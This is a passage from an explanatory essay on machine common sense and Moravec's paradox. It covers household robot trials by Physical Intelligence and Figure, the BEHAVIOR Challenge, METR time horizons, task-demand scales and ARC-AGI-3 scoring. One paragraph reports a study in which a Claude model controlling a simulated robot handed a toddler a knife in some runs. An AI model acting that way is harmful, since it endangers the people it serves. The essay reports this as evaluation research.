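For recent models, the evidence favours the first reading, but the lapses matter more than the comparison with Moses suggests. A change in background instructions unrelated to cars would not normally take a person from always right to always wrong. Common sense is also useful mainly because people apply it unasked. The doctor in McCarthy's cholera example treats the fluid loss without anyone reminding her that patients can die of it. A system that has the right fact but needs the right prompt to use it is still brittle in McCarthy's sense.

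A better experiment would take a few hundred everyday facts, put each into dozens of wordings and uses, and test current models and people on all of them. If the models contradicted themselves no more often than people did, it would be hard to keep calling their common sense an imitation. That description would become much more plausible if the models' accuracy rose and fell with how common each phrasing is on the web.

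### What a written question leaves out

Even consistent answers in such an experiment would not show that a machine could tidy a room. Of the 139 tests in Davis's survey, 102 used only text and seven took place in simulated physical surroundings. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about size and containers apply to interpreting the trophy sentence and to programming a robot to load boxes. But a model may have learned to use those facts only to interpret pronouns.

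The person who writes a question does part of the work of answering it by choosing which facts to include. The car-wash question mentions a car, a distance and an errand, but leaves out irrelevant details such as the colour of the front door. In a real room, the machine has to pick out what matters for itself, a job that doctors did for MYCIN. ClockBench suggests that models that otherwise reason very well can go wrong at this earlier stage. Engineers now use language models to direct robots, but a robot can't work out how tightly to grip a full mug or how fast to turn just from knowing that the mug can spill.

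Written tests can be too harsh as well. A person who absent-mindedly walked to the car wash would notice on arrival that the car was missing and go back for it. The test ends once the machine has given its advice, so it can't measure whether the machine would also notice the mistake and correct it.

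## Trials of robots on household tasks

A robot needs several abilities to tidy a room. In one *HomeBody* demonstration, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked a humanoid robot to put all the coffee bags "in the middle" of a kitchen and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. To do this in a kitchen it has never seen, the robot must understand the request, including that "the middle" means the kitchen island, and know what belongs where. It must also find the cartons, walk to them, pick them up without crushing them, and try again if one slips.

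Getting to the right place is usually the easiest physical part of a household task for a robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of the state of robotics for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that navigation was far more advanced than object handling. They point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

They also rated six household chores on a five-level scale that runs from early research to commercial use. In February 2026 they put folding laundry and tidying a bedroom at the middle level, which means robots could do most of the job in controlled conditions. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the rubbish were one level lower, and cooking simple meals was at the lowest level.

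### How a vision-language-action model works

Most robots in recent household trials run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually build one from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Its training on web data has already linked the word "mug" with images of many thousands of mugs.

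The engineers then train the network on demonstrations, most of which come from *teleoperation*, where a person controls the robot from a distance. Many times a second, a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's commands. The network learns to predict the commands from the images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink". This resembles training a language model, except that the network predicts movements instead of words.

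In use, the network outputs a short sequence of movements, the robot carries it out, and the network uses new camera images to produce the next sequence. The model π0.5, for example, first generates the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then outputs one second of movement as 50 small adjustments.

Large networks are too slow to react to a slipping glass, so some designs add a smaller, much faster one. The humanoid-robot company Figure describes such a design in *Helix*, its account of the first version of its model. The large network interprets the scene and the instruction and passes the result to the smaller one as a list of numbers. The smaller network, which receives the same images, sets the positions of the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It also estimates how much of the task is complete, so that the robot can stop when it has finished.

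Robots that learn from demonstrations can struggle to recover from mistakes, because skilled operators make few of them and the recordings therefore contain few examples of recovery. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off course, the camera image differs slightly from anything in the training data, the next prediction is slightly worse, and the error grows. Developers therefore add recordings of corrections or let the robot practise and learn from its own failures.

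### Physical Intelligence's robots in new homes

In 2025, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data. The robot, a wheeled base with two arms, made beds and put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in drawers. The company ran most of its comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, then tried the robot in three real homes. Rivière and Denain note that π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test rooms, but often failed on its first try.

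The company also trained versions of the model without some of the data to find out which data mattered. In tests unlike anything in the training data, the full model followed the instruction 94% of the time. Without pictures and text from the web, the rate fell to 80%. Without recordings of other robots in many other homes, it fell to 33%. In more familiar tests, the success rate was 83% with the web data and 82% without it. General knowledge from the web apparently helped the robot work out which unfamiliar object the instruction referred to, but not how to pick it up.

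These success rates give partial credit. A robot that puts away five of six dishes scores 83% on such a measure but zero on *full-task success*, which counts only trials where the robot finished everything. Both measures are reasonable. A robot that leaves one dish still saves its owner most of the work, but it saves less if the owner has to check the whole kitchen each time.

Physical Intelligence's next major step was a single general model that did not need separate training for each skill. Its April 2026 announcement, *π0.7*, compares the model with specialists that the company had trained by reinforcement learning to fold laundry, make espresso and build cardboard boxes. The general model matched their success rates and sometimes worked faster. However, its training data included recordings made while training the specialists. The result shows that one network can perform several tasks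 as well as specialists, but the company had still needed specialists to develop those skills.

Other evidence favours general training as a starting point. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison that used 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. A model trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned did as well as or better than single-task models on nearly all the tasks. Language models made the same move from single-task training to general training with fine-tuning several years earlier.

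π0.7 also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. Its success rate matched that of experienced human operators who were folding laundry by remote control of those arms for the first time. They had an average of 375 hours of practice at teleoperation, mostly useful on lighter robots. The comparison is fair to both sides, but it sets a low bar, since the same people would have folded the shirts far better with their own hands.

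### Thirty rented homes

The largest published trial in unfamiliar homes is Figure's. On 17 September 2026, the company released results from tests of a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure had rented the homes, according to the Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by 腾讯科技, so presumably no families were living there during the tests.

Before each run, staff set up one of three chores for the robots by scattering toys around a living room, dropping towels in a heap or messing up a bed. The robots used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. Figure collected no training data in those homes, and the toys, towels and bedding differed from those in its recordings of the chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) adds that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and that the evaluations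 were blind. If a person had to step in for safety, the run counted as a failure.

Figure tested two versions of the system. One was first trained on Index, the company's very large collection of recordings of people doing everyday things, while the other started from random weights. Both then had the same training on the three chores, using recordings made elsewhere. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart.

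| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, within a minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, within three minutes each | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place and the duvet smooth, within a minute per pillow and per side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
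| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. With 420 trials, chance could move the 56% result by about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more if some homes were much harder than others. Chance therefore does not explain the large difference between the versions. But the company ran the trial on its own product, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently reviewed the results.

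The comparison does not show whether Index is better than the usual starting point. Developers of household robots rarely start from random weights, and most start from a vision-language model, as Figure did with its previous system, Helix 02. A third version that started from a vision-language model and had the same training on the chores would have shown how much the recordings of people add to what a robot can learn from web data. Figure did report that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on one chore with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

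These systems were also specialised. Figure fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each chore and used that copy in all 30 homes. No robot had to decide which chore a room needed, or whether a toy belonged in the basket or on a shelf, because the task fixed these choices in advance. The failures therefore occurred almost entirely in seeing, moving, handling objects and recovering from mistakes. They support Moravec's claim about perception and movement, but provide very little evidence for or against Minsky's claim about everyday knowledge.

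### The 12% figure

Company trials are hard to compare because each company picks its own chores, robots and scoring. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), organised from Stanford, gave all entrants the same 50 household tasks and 10,000 demonstrations totalling more than 1,200 hours. The organisers took the tasks from a list of 1,000 activities they had based on a survey of what people wanted robots to do. The robots and houses are simulated.

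Robot Learning Collective won the BEHAVIOR Challenge, completing 12.4% of full tasks on test cases that the organisers had kept hidden. An Nvidia team came second with 11.4%, according to the challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The organisers ranked teams by a score that gives partial credit for each part of the goal achieved, and the winner scored 0.26 out of 1. Some teams did worse on the hidden cases than on the public ones. Huawei's entry, for example, completed 12.8% of tasks on the public cases but only 7.6% on the hidden ones.

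Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* states that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, and news articles have repeated the claim. That figure is probably the BEHAVIOR winner's 12.4%, rounded. If so, it comes from a simulation in late 2025, and the tasks are "real" only in that they resemble things people do at home.

The difference between the 12% score on BEHAVIOR and Figure's 56% doesn't measure ten months of progress, because the tests differ. BEHAVIOR's tasks are more varied, and many require a robot to search several rooms and open, pour, wipe or cook things. The 2025 winner used one of Physical Intelligence's designs, as described in its report, *winning behavior 1k challenge*, so the low score isn't due to obsolete technology. A simulation is easier than a home in some ways because nothing wears out or breaks permanently, but imperfect simulation of friction and soft cloth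 can make objects harder to handle than real ones.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and supplied 20,000 demonstrations. The organisers again planned to test the best entries on hidden cases, and banned teams from running a task repeatedly and submitting the best attempt. They were due to announce the winners on 4 November, but the challenge's website still listed none on 17 November.

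### Failures of judgement and failures of handling

When a robot fails, it may have chosen the wrong action or carried out the right one badly. One way to find out which is to have a person take over either choosing the actions or carrying them out.

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the task in small steps. Because its arms and its control of them were the same both times, much of the first failure must have come from a lack of knowledge about what to do next.

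The company later used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. Its researchers searched the training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some from a public collection made with a different robot arm. The robot had evidently combined skills from different tasks, though air fryers were not completely new to it.

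In Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in October 2025, a language model controls a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and has to help deliver butter to someone in an office. The robot does not have to handle objects, but the model must find the delivered packages, work out which one probably contains butter, notice if the person has moved, and wait until they confirm they have taken it. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people who controlled the same robot through a similar interface completed 95%.

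Some of that gap came from a poor sense of space, because models would turn too far and lose track of which way they were facing. Some of it was social, because models often left before anyone had picked up the butter, though people made this mistake too. Poor dexterity cannot explain the gap, since the robot was a vacuum cleaner with no hands. All the models in the test are now at least a year old, and newer ones are much better at tasks with images.

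Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five newer Claude models from Anthropic in December for *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They described six everyday situations to the models in writing, and the models nearly always responded well. They then put the same models in control of a simulated robot in the same situations, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

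Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The contrast with the written version is more important. A model that refuses in text to give a toddler a knife has the relevant common sense. The researchers found that models controlling the robot often failed to understand their surroundings, and so didn't apply that knowledge. At least part of what looks like bad judgement is therefore a failure of perception. This resembles the car-wash question, where a model had the right fact and didn't apply it, except that here the model also had to discover the facts of the situation for itself.

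Some researchers now use general models to run robots with little or no robot-specific training. HomeBody connects a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to a set of ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. It also gives the model a memory of where it has seen things and tells it whether each action worked. The robot tidied the kitchen that had the coffee bags in it, and later fetched medicine that was out of view when the person asked for it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers in which Astra outperformed the best vision-language-action models at handling objects. If that result holds in real homes, the separation between a general "brain" and a specially trained "body" may matter less than most developers have assumed.

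### Sixty-one steps

In January 2026 Figure released a video of a robot using the company's Helix 02 model to empty and refill a dishwasher. The run took four minutes and consisted of 61 actions, as Ngo reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026). Figure states in *Introducing Helix 02* that nobody intervened or reset anything during the run.

A single successful run is compatible with a wide range of success rates. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that failures are independent, and that any failure ruins the task. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability

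*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that completes each of 61 steps 99% of the time would finish the whole task 0.99⁶¹, or about 54%, of the time. A company could film a perfect run in about two attempts, but an owner who used the robot for this task every day would see it fail nearly every other day. To finish the task 95% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/61), or about 99.92%, on each step, which is one failure in roughly 1,200 steps instead of one in 100.

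The same formula helps explain Helix 2.5's results. Tidying toys had the lowest success rate of the three chores, at 40%, but it also had the most parts. If a run involved 14 toys and each was equally difficult, a 40% chance of putting them all away implies a success rate of about 94% per toy. The 62% success rate for four towels implies only 89% per towel. By this estimate, the robot was more reliable with each toy than with each towel, and tidying toys had the lowest success rate because there were more of them.

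The effect of pretraining also looks different when measured per toy. Without Index, 5% of toy runs succeeded, which implies a success rate of about 81% per toy. Index therefore multiplied the success rate for the whole chore by eight, but cut failures per toy by two-thirds, from about 19% to 6%. Compounding exaggerates improvements when success is rare, but it can also hide them. A robot that improved from 50% to 80% per toy would still tidy all 14 toys in less than one run in twenty.

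The formula underestimates how often a robot that can correct its mistakes will succeed. If the robot notices each failure and can try a step up to *k* times, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and three attempts, that is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and the robot completes a task with 61 such steps about 94% of the time. It finishes the task far more often than the robot with a 99% success rate per step, even though it fails ten times as often on a single attempt.

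Figure's robots do retry after mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one that missed the last object in a tidying run, changed its angle and tried again. Infobae reports that others stepped back to get a better position, or walked around a bed to fix a fold. Figure lists this behaviour among the main benefits of pretraining on Index. That is plausible, because people in ordinary recordings constantly correct small errors. The estimate of 94% per toy already includes any successful retries.

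Retrying only helps with failures that the robot can detect and undo. Suppose that the robot that succeeds at 90% of steps breaks or spills something in a tenth of its failures. Those accidents affect 1% of steps, so its chance of completing all 61 steps can't exceed 54%, however often it retries. This is a particular problem in cooking. Rivière and Denain point out that its timing makes errors impossible to recover from, because a robot that stops to pick up a dropped spoon may return to a burnt sauce.

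The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A robot that cannot see clear glass will fail again on the second and third attempts, so retries help less than the formula predicts. If most failures happen in a few badly lit homes, the robot's success rate in other homes will be higher than its average. Separate results for each home would show buyers whether Helix 2.5 works well in some homes and badly in others, or fails about equally often everywhere.

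### Robots for sale and the people who operate them

A company can sell a useful service with an unreliable robot if a person takes over when the robot gets stuck, so sales figures and videos are poor evidence of what the robot can do by itself.

The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and the company planned to start US deliveries in 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. The expert sees into the home through the robot's cameras, a privacy problem that a fully autonomous robot would largely avoid.

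When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in October 2025, a 1X employee controlled the robot remotely for every chore she saw. NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person was making all the decisions, so the slowness came from the robot's body and the controls. Better software alone would not make that robot as quick as a person, although it might remove the need for the employee. Rivière and Denain add that 1X's video of NEO watering plants does not appear to show autonomous operation either.

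Other teleoperated robots have done much harder tasks. In January 2024 researchers at Stanford released videos of Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms, cooking a three-course meal while a person controlled it. Its simple grippers and ordinary motors were evidently good enough when a person did the seeing and deciding. This is some of the strongest evidence that the remaining problem is largely control rather than hardware, at least for chores that don't have to be done quickly.

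Speed may not matter much. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are two to ten times slower than people at household tasks, but they argue that a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the time. They think the range of tasks a robot can do and its ability to cope with change matter more. Unlike a factory, which can keep its surroundings the same for years, a home changes whenever someone buys new pans or moves the sofa.

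Figure does not yet sell to households. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, has suggested renting its robot for around $600 a month, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. At the success rates from the 30 homes, a robot that tried to tidy toys, fold four towels and make a bed every day would complete all three on about one day in six (0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67 = 0.17).

The robots that already earn money by folding cloth work outside the home. Robots from DYNA Robotics, which supplies commercial laundries, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the clients' quality checks. In a 24-hour test, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. At that rate, a robot would fold four in a row about 98% of the time, compared with Helix 2.5's 62% for four towels. DYNA's robot stays in one place and folds the same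 simple kind of item repeatedly, so most of the difference probably comes from the surroundings. Like car factories with welding robots, the laundry has made the domain nearly closed, which nobody can do for a family's bathroom.

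## Whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines

Language models do well on medical exams while robots still struggle to handle towels, which fits Pinker's slogan that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard. But a few well-known cases can't show that this is true of problems in general. In a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argued that the pattern may come entirely from the examples people choose.

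He sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Researchers find two of these groups interesting. Playing football is easy for people and hard for machines, so it makes a good test of progress. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, so companies invest heavily in it. The other two groups get little attention. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is. Predicting hit songs or share prices is hard for both, so researchers make almost no progress on it and seldom discuss it. Leaving out these two groups makes it seem that people and machines have opposite strengths.

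### How selection creates a correlation

Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of four groups. Whether a task is hard for people is then unrelated to whether it is hard for machines. Now suppose people remember all the interesting tasks but only a tenth of the dull ones.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 of 100 remembered | 100 of 100 remembered |
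| Hard for people | 100 of 100 remembered | 10 of 100 remembered |

In a balanced table like this, the correlation is the number of tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, minus the number that are easy for one and hard for the other, all divided by the total. For all 400 tasks it is (200 − 200)/400, or 0. For the 220 remembered tasks it is (20 − 200)/220, or −0.82, which looks like a strong inverse relationship.

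Selection can even reverse a real relationship. If 300 of the 400 tasks were either hard for both people and machines or easy for both, the true correlation would be (300 − 100)/400, or +0.5. If we forgot nine-tenths of those 300, the correlation among the tasks we remembered would be (30 − 100)/130, or −0.54.

The arithmetic shows that selection could produce the whole pattern, but we can't tell whether it did, because nobody knows how many tasks belong in each group. It isn't even clear how to count tasks, since 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 could be one task or two. Which group a task belongs in also depends on the standard of success. Narayanan counts NP-complete problems, a large family of mathematical problems, as hard for machines because computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no method can solve every large case quickly. Planning the shortest delivery route is a closely related problem,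 but software regularly finds very good routes through thousands of stops, which no person could do by hand.

His point about how the examples change over time is harder to answer. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012 neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects, and people stopped using the example. If people drop each example once machines master it, the remaining ones will always seem to confirm the slogan.

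### Longer tasks in software

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared people and models on software tasks, including dull ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave 170 tasks in programming and AI research to language models and skilled professionals. The professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate how long people would take. The tasks include picking out a certain type of file from four file names, which takes three seconds, and rewriting part of a financial program to make it much faster, which takes eight hours.

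Models failed more often at tasks that took people longer. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate, which is the opposite of what the slogan predicts. Kwa and colleagues describe each model with the formula

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time people need, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's "50% time horizon". For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, *h* was about 110 minutes. With β at 0.6, roughly its average value, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. By this formula o3 would complete 80% of tasks that take people 22 minutes, but only 35% of those that take 220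 minutes.

The formula is only approximate, since tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for models. With length held constant, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the environment changes during the work. The results also depend on who is timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

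The time a task takes people is also different from the expertise it requires. METR timed only trained professionals, so the study compares long expert tasks with short ones, and doesn't compare either with tasks any adult can do. It does show that, within software work, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same relationship in other fields, using published test scores. The relationship was strong in programming contests and weak for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suggests that a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the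 question is for them. In a collection of freelance programming jobs, the fee did not predict whether o1 would succeed.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, covered more subjects, and rated what each question requires instead of timing people. They wrote 18 scales, most for abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and everyday knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning with numbers.

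OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. On most scales, the models were less successful on questions with higher demands.

They also trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They scored it by AUROC, which is how often the program gave a random question the model got right a higher chance of success than a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on new collections of questions. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the questions' wording did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, at 0.79. *Capabilities Ain't All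 You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

These predictions would be impossible if the difficulty of tasks for machines had nothing to do with the abilities people recognise in themselves. But the ratings are judgements of what a question demands, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many people could answer each question. The questions also came from tests used in AI research, so the selection that worries Narayanan affects this study too. That selection probably makes the result more convincing, though. Test designers usually avoid questions that every model gets right or wrong. Leaving out tasks that are easy or hard for everyone should push the correlation towards what the slogan predicts, yet people and machines still tended to find the same things demanding.

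The study provides little evidence about common sense or physical skill. All its questions were text, and most required no reasoning about space or physical objects. Questions that needed a lot of everyday knowledge tended to need little logic or calculation, so few required both, although many situations at work and at home do.

### An index that assumes the paradox

Drawing tasks from a list of jobs avoids the problem of AI researchers choosing them. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes about 19,000 tasks across more than 900 occupations, from rigging cables to analysing markets. Schaal (2025) used O*NET in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* to estimate how easily AI could take over each task, based on Moravec's paradox and Erdil's essay about the paradox.

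Schaal had three language models score every task from 0 to 2 on each of four measures, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

- *Performance variance*: how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task. Large differences score high, on the theory that evolution has not made everyone good at it.
- *Data abundance*: how many digital examples of the task exist. Debugging software scores 2, and adjusting a machine by feel scores 0.
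- *Tacit knowledge*: how much the task depends on judgement and experience that are hard to put into words. Tasks that need years of experience score 0.
- *Algorithmic efficiency gap*: how much of an advantage the human brain has, for example in handling objects. Repairing plumbing scores 0.

A task's score is the average of the four. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double. An occupation with one core task at 1.5 and one minor task at 0.75 would score (2 × 1.5 + 0.75)/3 = 1.25.

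Management, science and technical jobs ranked as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Exposure generally rose with wages. The index correlated at 0.72 with an earlier one in which GPT-4 and human raters labelled the tasks that language models could speed up.

The apparent support for Moravec in these results is built into the scoring. The models had instructions to give low scores to tasks that require significant physical manipulation, so construction was bound to come out near the bottom. Schaal didn't measure whether any machine could do any of the tasks. The correlation of 0.72 shows that two similar rating methods agree, which is weak evidence that either is right. The scores correlated negatively with most older indices of exposure to AI, which were made before modern language models.

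The measures also conflict. The tacit-knowledge measure is based on the assumption that tasks needing long experience are hard to automate, which contradicts the idea that expert work is automated first. Designing trading strategies gets the top score for performance variance in the instructions, because a few traders do far better than the rest. Yet Narayanan uses predicting share prices as his example of something hard for both people and machines.

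Some of the ratings were unreliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash successfully rated only about 60% of the tasks, and it tended to give high scores to any job with "technician" in the title. That helps explain why pharmacy technicians ranked among the five most exposed occupations, a result Schaal flags as a possible error. The index is better understood as a forecast based on the paradox. Researchers could test this forecast later by measuring how well machines do the same tasks.

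### ARC-AGI's deliberately chosen puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers deliberately choose tasks from one of Narayanan's four groups.

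In the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a puzzle counted as easy for people if at least two people had solved it, and the designers removed all others from the test sets. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that panels of people solved every puzzle in that version, but the average individual scored only 60%. The best model score in May 2025 was 3.0%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores that low as no better than noise.

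The third version, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on it, explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player must work out what the keys do and how to win. The games use only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents, and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level at the first attempt.

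The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 50, it scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the first makes up only a fifteenth of the score. A model can therefore make some progress and still get a low score. One that finished only the first level of every game, in five times as many actions as people need, would score less than 0.3%.

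When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two September scores come from the same model, connected to the games by different software. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry notes it chooses from turn to turn. The March setup similarly fed each of the model's replies back to it on the next turn, so 0.50% and 62.7% are the figures to compare. The higher score comes from a setup that uses features of OpenAI's own service to keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. This lets the model build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

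This continuity made more difference than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the OpenAI setup with its reasoning setting turned off, about 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also benefited, solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

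TNW's headline is therefore misleading. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a setup that lets a model do the same is arguably a fairer comparison with people, though the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. The OpenAI setup differs from software that researchers write for particular games. With one such program, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0.0% on another, so it had learned nothing that carried over to the second game.

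Practice on similar games could have helped Astra, because developers can generate large numbers of them. The foundation believes this happened with earlier versions of the test. Gemini 3 used the test's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although its instructions did not mention it. The foundation designed the private games, which it uses for official scores, to differ from the 25 public ones so that such practice would help less.

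ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, so the benchmark can't show whether easy tasks in general are hard for machines. It does show that some are, and how long they stay hard. The first version stayed hard for about five years and the third for about six months. Each time, the designers looked for new tasks that machines still failed, much as people discussing Moravec's paradox replaced computer vision with other examples.

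### What Moravec compared

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared particular skills, such as playing checkers and moving about like a one-year-old, and never claimed a correlation across all tasks. His comparison was accurate in 1988, and adding noughts and crosses or share prices to the list doesn't affect it. Narayanan also doubts Moravec's evolutionary explanation, but the comparison could be right even if the explanation is wrong.

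His criticism is much more damaging to Pinker's version, which has no such limits, and to forecasts based on it. If difficulty for people predicted ease for machines, you could infer that machines will do scientific research before they fold clothes because research is harder for people. The measurements from METR and from Zhou and colleagues don't support such a rule.

### Within fields and between them

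Difficulty for people is a reasonable guide to difficulty for machines within some fields, especially programming, but a poor guide between fields. Using data up to March 2025, METR found that models had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, meaning that they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

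Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use. With β at 0.6, METR's formula gives it a 61% chance of completing a one-hour software task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-minute computer task. The task that is quicker for people is harder for the model, even though longer tasks are harder for it within each field. Mixing tasks from the two fields could therefore show no correlation, or a negative one, between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for the model. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and someone could take it as proof of the slogan.

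Zhou and colleagues' scales may explain why the fields differ. In their example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is below the required level, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that. People have different strengths and weaknesses, so the same task may be easy for them.

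Computer use is a good example, because AI's weakness there seems to be partly in perception. According to Epoch AI, people completed around 73% of the everyday computer tasks in one test, taking a median of about 112 seconds per task, while the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. The test's designers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. This supports Moravec's claim about perception, but the gap did not last. METR estimated in 2025 that AI's computer use was about two years behind its software work and improving at a similar rate, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had slightly surpassed the human score on a revised version of the test.

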